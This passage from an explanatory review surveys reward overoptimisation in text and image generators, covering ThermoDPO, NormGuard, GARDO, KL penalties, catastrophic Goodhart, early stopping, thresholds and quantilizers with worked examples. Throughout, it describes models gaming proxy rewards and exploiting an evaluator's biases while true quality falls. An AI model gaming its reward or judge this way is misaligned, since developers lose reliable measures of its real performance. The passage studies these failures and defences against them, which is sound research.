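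### The Stable Diffusion 3.5 experiment

For lettering, Han and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generate 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts. A text reader ranked the images, and the researchers kept one winner and one loser per prompt. The table gives results at a guidance scale of 4.5.

| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
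| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with a KL term | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

Han and colleagues report that FlowDPO's sample images were noticeably degraded even with the KL term, while ThermoDPO's looked closer to the original model's. If they are right, a developer who relied on the scores would have missed most of the damage, because FlowDPO with the KL term produced the most legible text and its other two scores stayed close to where they started.

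ThermoDPO scored 5 points lower on text accuracy than the KL version. Its average improvement across four measures was 16.0%, compared with 13.8% for the KL version, but at a guidance scale of 2 the two were nearly equal, at 4.7% and 4.8%. At a guidance scale of 4.5, training only on the preferred images gave the best GenEval and HPSv3 scores but a smaller gain in legibility.

One person compared images for 30 prompts, judging text accuracy and visual quality separately, with ties allowed. The judge found ThermoDPO competitive on text and generally preferred it for visual quality. However, the judge was one of the paper's authors, and the paper does not mention hiding which method made each image. The sample is also small. If there were no ties and no real difference between the methods, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would still occur about one time in ten. The visible degradation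 is plausible, but independent judges need to confirm it.

### Limiting the length of the velocity

Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NORMGUARD*, looked for a specific change that accompanies the damage. A velocity is a long list of numbers, and its norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of their squares. When PickScore was the reward, three training methods, including a form of DPO, increased the norm of Stable Diffusion 3.5's velocities by 5% to 15% at every step.

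The finished image is the starting noise plus all the movement the velocities produce. If every velocity becomes longer by a fraction δ and keeps its direction, the result is

new image = (1 + δ) · old image − δ · noise.

When the velocities grow longer by a fraction δ, the sum of the squares of the numbers in the model's internal version of the image grows by roughly 2δ, so velocities 10% longer add about 20%. After a decoder turns these numbers into pixels, the increase shows up as stronger contrast, over-sharpened edges and unnatural colour. In two settings, Pan and colleagues found that training increased the variation in brightness within images by 24% and 46%.

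Strong guidance also lengthens velocities, and shortening them again during generation repairs those images. This did not work after training. The reward hardly changed, but the images still looked over-sharpened and had unnatural lighting, apparently because the rest of the network had adapted to the longer velocities. NormGuard therefore adds a penalty during training:

penalty = λ · max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v_ref‖²) / ‖v_ref‖²).

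If the reference velocity is (5, 0), a KL penalty is the same for changes to (5.5, 0) and (5, 0.5), because both have a squared distance of 0.25. NormGuard's penalty with λ = 1 is 0.21 for the first change, which makes the velocity 10% longer, and 0.01 for the second, which mostly changes its direction. NormGuard does not penalise changes that shorten the velocity.

The next table compares training with and without NormGuard. FLUX.2 is a 4-billion-parameter image model, and NFT and AWM are reinforcement learning methods. The realism score comes from a detector of AI-made images. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each version's images, excluding ties.

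| Model, method and reward | Reward score, without / with | Realism, without / with | GPT-4.1's preference, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, NFT, PickScore | 0.869 / 0.866 | 0.248 / 0.310 | 30% / 67% |
| SD 3.5, DPO, PickScore | 0.849 / 0.851 | 0.468 / 0.472 | 20% / 47% |
| SD 3.5, AWM, PickScore | 0.869 / 0.880 | 0.283 / 0.269 | 23% / 73% |
| FLUX.2, NFT, PickScore | 0.905 / 0.910 | 0.239 / 0.274 | 46% / 51% |
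| FLUX.2, AWM, PickScore | 0.886 / 0.886 | 0.277 / 0.320 | 38% / 55% |
| SD 3.5, NFT, HPSv2 | 0.308 / 0.309 | 0.218 / 0.299 | 47% / 52% |
| FLUX.2, NFT, HPSv2 | 0.315 / 0.311 | 0.240 / 0.274 | 36% / 60% |

With NormGuard, realism rose in six of the seven settings and the reward barely changed. Pan and colleagues had expected the reward to stay about the same, because they estimated from 6,400 samples that a longer velocity raised it for some prompts, lowered it for others and had almost no effect on average. GPT-4.1 preferred NormGuard in all seven settings, though only narrowly in two, and a second AI judge also preferred it in all seven.

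Stopping training earlier did not match NormGuard's realism. With FLUX.2 and NFT, the model trained without NormGuard scored 0.259 for realism at step 160 and 0.240 at step 200, compared with 0.274 with NormGuard. An ordinary KL penalty was not a substitute either. Adding NormGuard to the penalty raised realism from 0.256 to 0.329 at one penalty weight and from 0.270 to 0.278 at another.

All these tests used preference scores as the reward, so they do not show whether NormGuard would protect a model rewarded for its lettering. Pan and colleagues also exclude Flow-GRPO, whose updates depend less directly on the velocity.

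### Penalising only doubtful scores

In Han et al.'s approach, the trained model should normally keep its images close to the original model's. He et al. stress that the original model may not be good enough to stay close to. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw one to nine objects, then asked it for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. After training, it succeeded 9% of the time with a KL penalty of weight 0.04 and 28% with no penalty. With their own method, GARDO, it succeeded 38% of the time.

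GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. It compares each image with the others in its batch:

doubt = share beaten on the reward − average share beaten on two other scores.

The other scores are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If an image is more legible than 95% of the batch but beats 20% on one of these scores and 30% on the other, its doubt is 0.95 minus the average of the two, 0.25, which gives 0.70. An equally legible image that beats 80% and 70% has a doubt of 0.20. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest doubt and lets the others change freely. That share rises or falls slightly when doubt moves outside its recent range.

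Besides this selective penalty, GARDO regularly replaces the reference model with the current one, at least every 100 steps, much as Ackermann and colleagues did for text. It also multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, so that near-duplicates are rewarded less. It does this only for above-average images, so that poor images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

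The table shows the lettering results after 600 steps. Variety is the average dissimilarity between images for the same prompt. Every score except text accuracy comes from DrawBench prompts. The runs with no penalty and those with a uniform penalty leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
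| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.37 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |

GARDO's main advantage over the uniform penalty was speed. It reached the text accuracy of an unpenalised model while keeping quality near its original level, but the uniform penalty scored slightly higher on HPSv3 and PickScore. GARDO lost much of its protection without the variety term, so the selective penalty accounts for only part of that protection. The experiments did not test the selective penalty separately from the changing reference model.

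The two penalties also had different weights, 0.01 for the uniform one and 0.04 for GARDO. GARDO's penalty applied to only one image in ten, so its weight averaged 0.004 across all images and it restrained the model less overall. When training continued to 1,400 steps, GARDO's text accuracy rose to 0.96 and its HPSv3 score fell to 9.51, below the original model's.

A test with GenEval as the reward and NFT as the training method used a weight of 0.04 for both the uniform penalty and GARDO. After 400 steps, the uniform penalty had reached a GenEval score of 0.72 and an HPSv3 score of 11.51, while GARDO had reached 0.95 and 12.17. After 1,200 steps, the uniform penalty had reached only 0.90 on GenEval, and its HPSv3 score had fallen to 10.04. This is stronger evidence for GARDO than the lettering test, but variety under GARDO still fell from 21.84 to 14.57, barely better than the 13.87 with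 the uniform penalty at 400 steps.

GARDO measures uncertainty by how much the scores disagree, but disagreement does not always mean that a score is wrong. An image of a correctly spelt but drab road sign may rank high for legibility and low for beauty, and the text reader's high score would be correct.

### Distance, direction and doubt

These methods all weaken optimisation towards the target, but they limit different things. A KL penalty limits the overall amount of change. NormGuard and ThermoDPO restrict its direction. NormGuard discourages longer velocities, and ThermoDPO discourages changes that make the model worse at the winning images. GARDO penalises only the minority of images whose rewards are not supported by other scorers' ratings.

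These methods might differ in how well they prevent giant lettering. A KL penalty would discourage it if the original model almost never painted words that way. NormGuard might not, since large letters do not necessarily require longer velocities. ThermoDPO depends on winning images chosen by a text reader, so if large letters are easier for that reader to recognise, the winners could already contain them. GARDO would intervene only if the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward ranked images with giant lettering low. None of the four studies measured lettering size, so it is not known which method would work best.

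## When a soft target helps and when it cannot

A KL penalty protected quality in some of the text and image experiments but did little in others. The theory helps explain the difference. A penalty controls how far a generator moves towards the proxy, but whether that movement improves the output depends on how the proxy relates to real quality.

### What a KL penalty does to each output

Suppose a developer trains a generator to maximise

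average proxy score − KL(trained generator ‖ reference model) / λ.

Here λ is the strength of the push. The penalty's weight is 1/λ, so a large λ means a weak penalty. The best distribution gives each output x the probability

q(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · proxy(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is its probability under the reference model and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. For any two outputs, this gives the odds formula that He and colleagues used, except that their λ was the penalty's weight.

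To see why no other distribution does better, take logarithms, which gives λ · proxy(x) = log(q(x)/p(x)) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective shows that any distribution r earns

(log Z − KL(r ‖ q)) / λ.

The KL divergence between r and q is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, so q scores highest. Softened best-of-n applies the same reweighting to a sample of n answers, and guidance in image models approximates this reweighting.

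Changing λ moves the generator along a single path that starts at the reference model. If training without a penalty follows much the same path, a penalty only determines how far along it the generator goes, which may be why Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping.

### The covariance rule

When λ is very small, exp(λ · proxy) is close to 1 + λ · proxy. The reweighting then multiplies each output's probability by about 1 + λ · (proxy − average proxy), and average quality changes as follows:

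change in average quality ≈ λ · covariance of proxy and quality.

The covariance is positive if the reference model's outputs with above-average proxy scores tend to have above-average quality. A gentle push towards higher scores improves quality only in that case. If the covariance is negative, even the gentlest push of this kind lowers quality.

The same rule applies at every later point on the path, using the covariance under the distribution reached at that point. In the usual case of overoptimisation, quality rises while this covariance is positive and peaks when the covariance reaches zero. The proxy score never falls, because it changes in proportion to its own variance, which cannot be negative.

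A developer can check the sign of the covariance before optimising by having people rate a sample of the reference model's ordinary outputs. With many prompts, the relevant covariance is calculated among outputs for the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. The rule works for any quality a single output can have, such as accuracy or tone. Variety is a property of a collection of outputs, so the developer has to check it separately.

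### One generator and two proxies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes an example with only five possible outputs, which makes exact calculation possible.

| Output | Probability before optimisation | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
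| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A scores the common outputs roughly correctly but badly overrates two rare ones. Proxy B scores three outputs exactly right and c nearly right, but it gives its highest score to the most common output, which is worthless. The covariance with true quality is about +0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B. At λ = 0.1, the rule predicts a rise in quality of 0.0103 under proxy A, and the actual rise is 0.0104.

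| Strength λ | Proxy A score | Quality under A | Proxy B score | Quality under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

Under proxy A, moderate optimisation more than doubles quality by moving probability from a to c. Stronger optimisation moves probability on to d and e. Under proxy B, quality falls as soon as optimisation begins, so the best strength is zero.

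Best-of-n gives a similar result. With proxy A, quality peaks at 0.68 when n is 8 and falls to about 0.10 when n is 1,000. The example also includes a method meant to resemble changing a prompt, which can shift probability only a limited amount along a fixed scale from a to e. This limit keeps quality at 0.60 under proxy A, but under proxy B the method shifts probability towards a and quality falls to 0.04. Restricting how a generator can change gives little protection when the proxy overrates something the generator already does often.

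### How much error a KL limit allows

An output's error is its proxy score minus its true quality. If all errors lie within a range of width M, then

increase in average error ≤ M · √(KL / 2).

Moving probability between outputs can change the average error by at most M times the share of probability moved. Pinsker's inequality limits that share to √(KL / 2).

The bound can be very loose. Proxy A's errors run from −0.10 to 0.90, so M is 1. At λ = 1 the KL divergence is 0.058 nats, and the bound allows 0.17 of extra error, although the actual increase is only 0.007. The proxy score rises by 0.11, which is less than 0.17, so a developer who knew only the bound could not rule out a fall in quality.

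Moving a generator further from its starting distribution does not always increase the average error. Suppose three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. Raising the probability of a different output to 70% moves the generator 0.28 nats from its starting distribution and reduces the average error. The error increases if the overrated output's probability rises from 33% to 40%, even though the generator moves only 0.013 nats.

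### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound is useless if errors can be arbitrarily large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They proved that if a reference model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some other generator can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

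For example, suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above t is 1/t³. One altered generator gives answers that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is about 15 points higher, and its KL divergence from the original generator is 0.15 nats. Another gives answers that score above a million one time in 100,000. It also gains about 15 points, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e^−t instead, which is not heavy-tailed, each point gained this way would require about 1 nat of divergence, however extreme the answers.

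The altered generators almost always answer as before, so average true quality hardly changes if it is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart: the proxy score rises sharply, but quality is no better than the reference model's. No KL penalty prevents this, however large its weight, because with heavy-tailed scores Z in the reweighting formula is infinite for every λ above zero, so no best distribution exists.

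The theorem shows that such generators exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the proxy score and the KL divergence. They looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for a chatbot's answers mostly resembled a bell curve, though one of the three tests was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model scored unusually highly. The best they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible text, so extreme scores may still exist.

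Many proxies have a maximum score, including rubric rewards and the text-recognition reward for lettering. A maximum does not prevent overoptimisation, which occurs in the five-output example even though every score lies between 0 and 1.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues' generators got worse, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality.

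They give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers within 1 point of average it adds random noise with a larger spread. The noise averages zero at every level of quality and is not heavy-tailed. Even so, nearly all the extreme scores go to middling answers, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among middling answers the better ones reach an extreme score more easily, which makes it 1.)

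### Strong, weak and benign forms

The result of selecting for ever higher proxy scores depends on both the tails and the dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign form and defined all three by what happens to outputs above a proxy threshold as that threshold rises.

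| Form | Average quality as the threshold rises | A case where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed quality with independent, light-tailed errors |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, but the proxy stops distinguishing between the selected outputs | Quality and errors follow bell curves, and quality varies more |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Quality between 0 and 1, with errors that have no upper limit |
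| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Worse outputs tend to get larger errors |

For bell curves, the average quality of outputs with proxy scores above a high threshold m is about

m · covariance of proxy and quality / variance of proxy.

The covariance therefore determines the direction at every strength of optimisation, and it must be positive if quality varies more than the errors do.

In a simple case of the weak form, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent error drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. Once the score threshold passes 1, raising it further wastes effort but does no damage, because the average quality of the selected outputs stays at 0.90.

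Majka and El-Mhamdi illustrate the strong form of Goodhart's law with a proxy whose largest errors tend to occur on the worst outputs. In the simplest version, average quality is 1 before selection and about 1/m among outputs scoring above a threshold m, so a threshold of 100 lowers it to about 0.01. Quality fell even faster when they made the errors less heavy-tailed, so thinner tails are not always safer when errors depend on quality.

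The labels "weak" and "strong" describe where optimisation ends, not how much quality is lost. In the five-output example, unlimited optimisation of proxy A ends at output e, whose quality of 0.10 is a third of the starting level. This is still a weak case under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, because the minimum quality is 0. Proxy B ends at output a and is a strong case.

An ordinary correlation between proxy and quality is not enough to distinguish these forms. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of outputs by proxy score can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. If the errors follow a bell curve, their formula puts the limit for a correlation of 0.99 at roughly one output in 50 billion.

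### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out when to stop optimising a proxy if the developer knows roughly how far it is from the true reward. They describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward gives each action a value, so it corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviours. The difference between the proxy and the true reward can then be measured as an angle, and the developer has to supply an upper limit, θ, for that angle.

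Training at first moves straight in the proxy's direction. It then meets a limit on what is possible, like the shared resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and has to slide along it. If it is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest rate. The true reward could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the movement, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90°. The rule is therefore to stop when

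proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ · fastest possible rate.

If θ is 30°, training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest rate. This rule guarantees that no true reward within θ of the proxy has started to fall. It also gives the best worst-case result on the training path if the proxy's rate of gain keeps falling.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent must cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it stopped so early that it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. In most cases the true reward would have kept rising. The method suits applications where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. The guarantee fails if the developer's estimate of θ is too small, and nobody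 has shown how to measure such distances for a large text or image generator.

### Aiming for a threshold

A developer can also choose a proxy score that is high enough and give no reward for exceeding it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy, METEOR, compared the words and phrasing of each reply with those of a reference reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers measured quality by averaging several other automatic metrics that were not part of the reward.

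For each proxy, they estimated the score at which quality began to fall and used it as the threshold. The most successful version kept the KL divergence as small as possible while holding both average scores at their thresholds. It did so by maximising

−KL + Σ μₖ · (average score on proxy k − threshold k).

The program raises the weight μₖ while a score is below its threshold and lowers it while the score is above. The weight can become negative, so the program can penalise a score that stays above its threshold. A slightly less successful version stopped lowering the weight at zero, so it could stop rewarding such a score but never penalise it.

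For any fixed weights, the best distribution is again the reference model's, reweighted by exp(Σ μₖ · proxyₖ). A threshold therefore works like a KL penalty whose strength adjusts automatically. It is a hard target for the average score, which has to reach an exact value, but any single reply can score well above or below that value.

Both versions did better on the held-out metrics than training with fixed weights. The main version also stayed more stable when Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long. Thresholds 10% too low or too high gave worse results. The same happens in the five-output example, where the best threshold for proxy A's average score is about 0.79. Quality is 0.67 at that threshold, 0.64 at one 10% lower and 0.60 at one 10% higher.

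The known guarantee is that, in an idealised version of the problem, the average of the generators produced during training converges to the best generator that meets the thresholds. It does not cover whether the thresholds are any good, which depends on how the developer chose them.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed another alternative to maximising, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's outputs by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q:

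new probability = p(x) / q for outputs in the top fraction, and 0 for all others.

With q = 0.1, a developer could generate 100 outputs and pick one at random from the ten with the highest scores.

No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any hidden cost that is never negative,

average cost ≤ average cost under the reference model / q.

If the reference model makes a defamatory claim in one answer in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most one in 1,000, even if the proxy gives defamatory answers the highest scores. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other method gets a higher proxy score without making some output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model.

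A KL penalty has no such cap, because it limits only an average. In the five-output example, output e becomes 67 times as likely as before under a push of λ = 20. With best-of-n, no output can become more than n times as likely, but at n = 1,000 this cap restricts very little.

The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure improvement. With proxy A, drawing from the top 20% leaves outputs c, d and e and raises quality to 0.79, higher than any KL penalty achieves. Drawing from the top 4% leaves only d and e, and quality is 0.36. With proxy B, the top half contains only output a, which is worthless.

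According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilization makes most sense when outputs can be much worse than the proxy suggests but not much better. If the possible hidden loss is small, a developer may do better by choosing the highest-scoring output. If outputs can also have very large hidden benefits, any q below 1 might remove the outputs that provide them, so the only safe choice is to leave the reference model unchanged.

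The next table compares the four designs.

| Design | What limits the push | Known guarantee | What the developer has to choose or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A cost for moving away from the reference model | Extra error of at most M · √(KL / 2) | The strength λ, and the range of errors M |
| Early stopping | A minimum rate of gain in the proxy | No fall in any true reward within an angle θ of the proxy | The angle θ |
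| Threshold | No reward for exceeding a set score | In an idealised setting, training reaches the threshold | The threshold |
| Quantilizer | A cap on how much more likely an output can become | Hidden cost of at most 1/q times the original | The fraction q |

### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

Each design leaves the developer with a number to choose, and the right choice depends on the proxy's errors. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know these errors well enough in advance, because human goals are too vague and dependent on context to write down as a formula. Without a formula, developers cannot work out how the errors are distributed, including how heavy their tail is. They therefore cannot predict which form of Goodhart's law applies or where quality will start to fall. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with people losing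 control of general-purpose AI systems, and they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

A developer who cannot calculate the breaking point in advance may still be able to detect it. Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted their thresholds during a single training run by repeatedly checking held-out metrics, which took much less computation than several separate runs. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula remained accurate well beyond the data they had used to choose it.

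As in the essay example, the estimate does not have to be very precise. Under proxy A, quality is still 0.59 at half the best strength and 0.57 at twice the best strength. The covariance rule can also identify a proxy like B before training begins. In the five-output example, 100 accurately rated outputs would almost always be enough to show that the covariance is negative.

All of this relies on evaluators that stay independent of the optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that new prompts can reveal whether a system has memorised its test cases, but if the same judge marks the new answers, they cannot reveal whether the system is exploiting that judge's bias. A different judge may reveal the bias. A developer who repeatedly uses an evaluator to decide when to stop is also optimising for that evaluator, so a final check needs prompts not used in development.

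Held-out evaluators are good at finding a gradual decline across many outputs, but much worse at finding rare failures. A generator that gives an extreme answer one time in 100,000 would probably pass a check of 10,000 answers, because the sample has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Missing an extreme answer matters little when it is merely useless. When it could do serious damage, a quantilizer's cap gives some protection, but only if the reference model rarely produces such answers.
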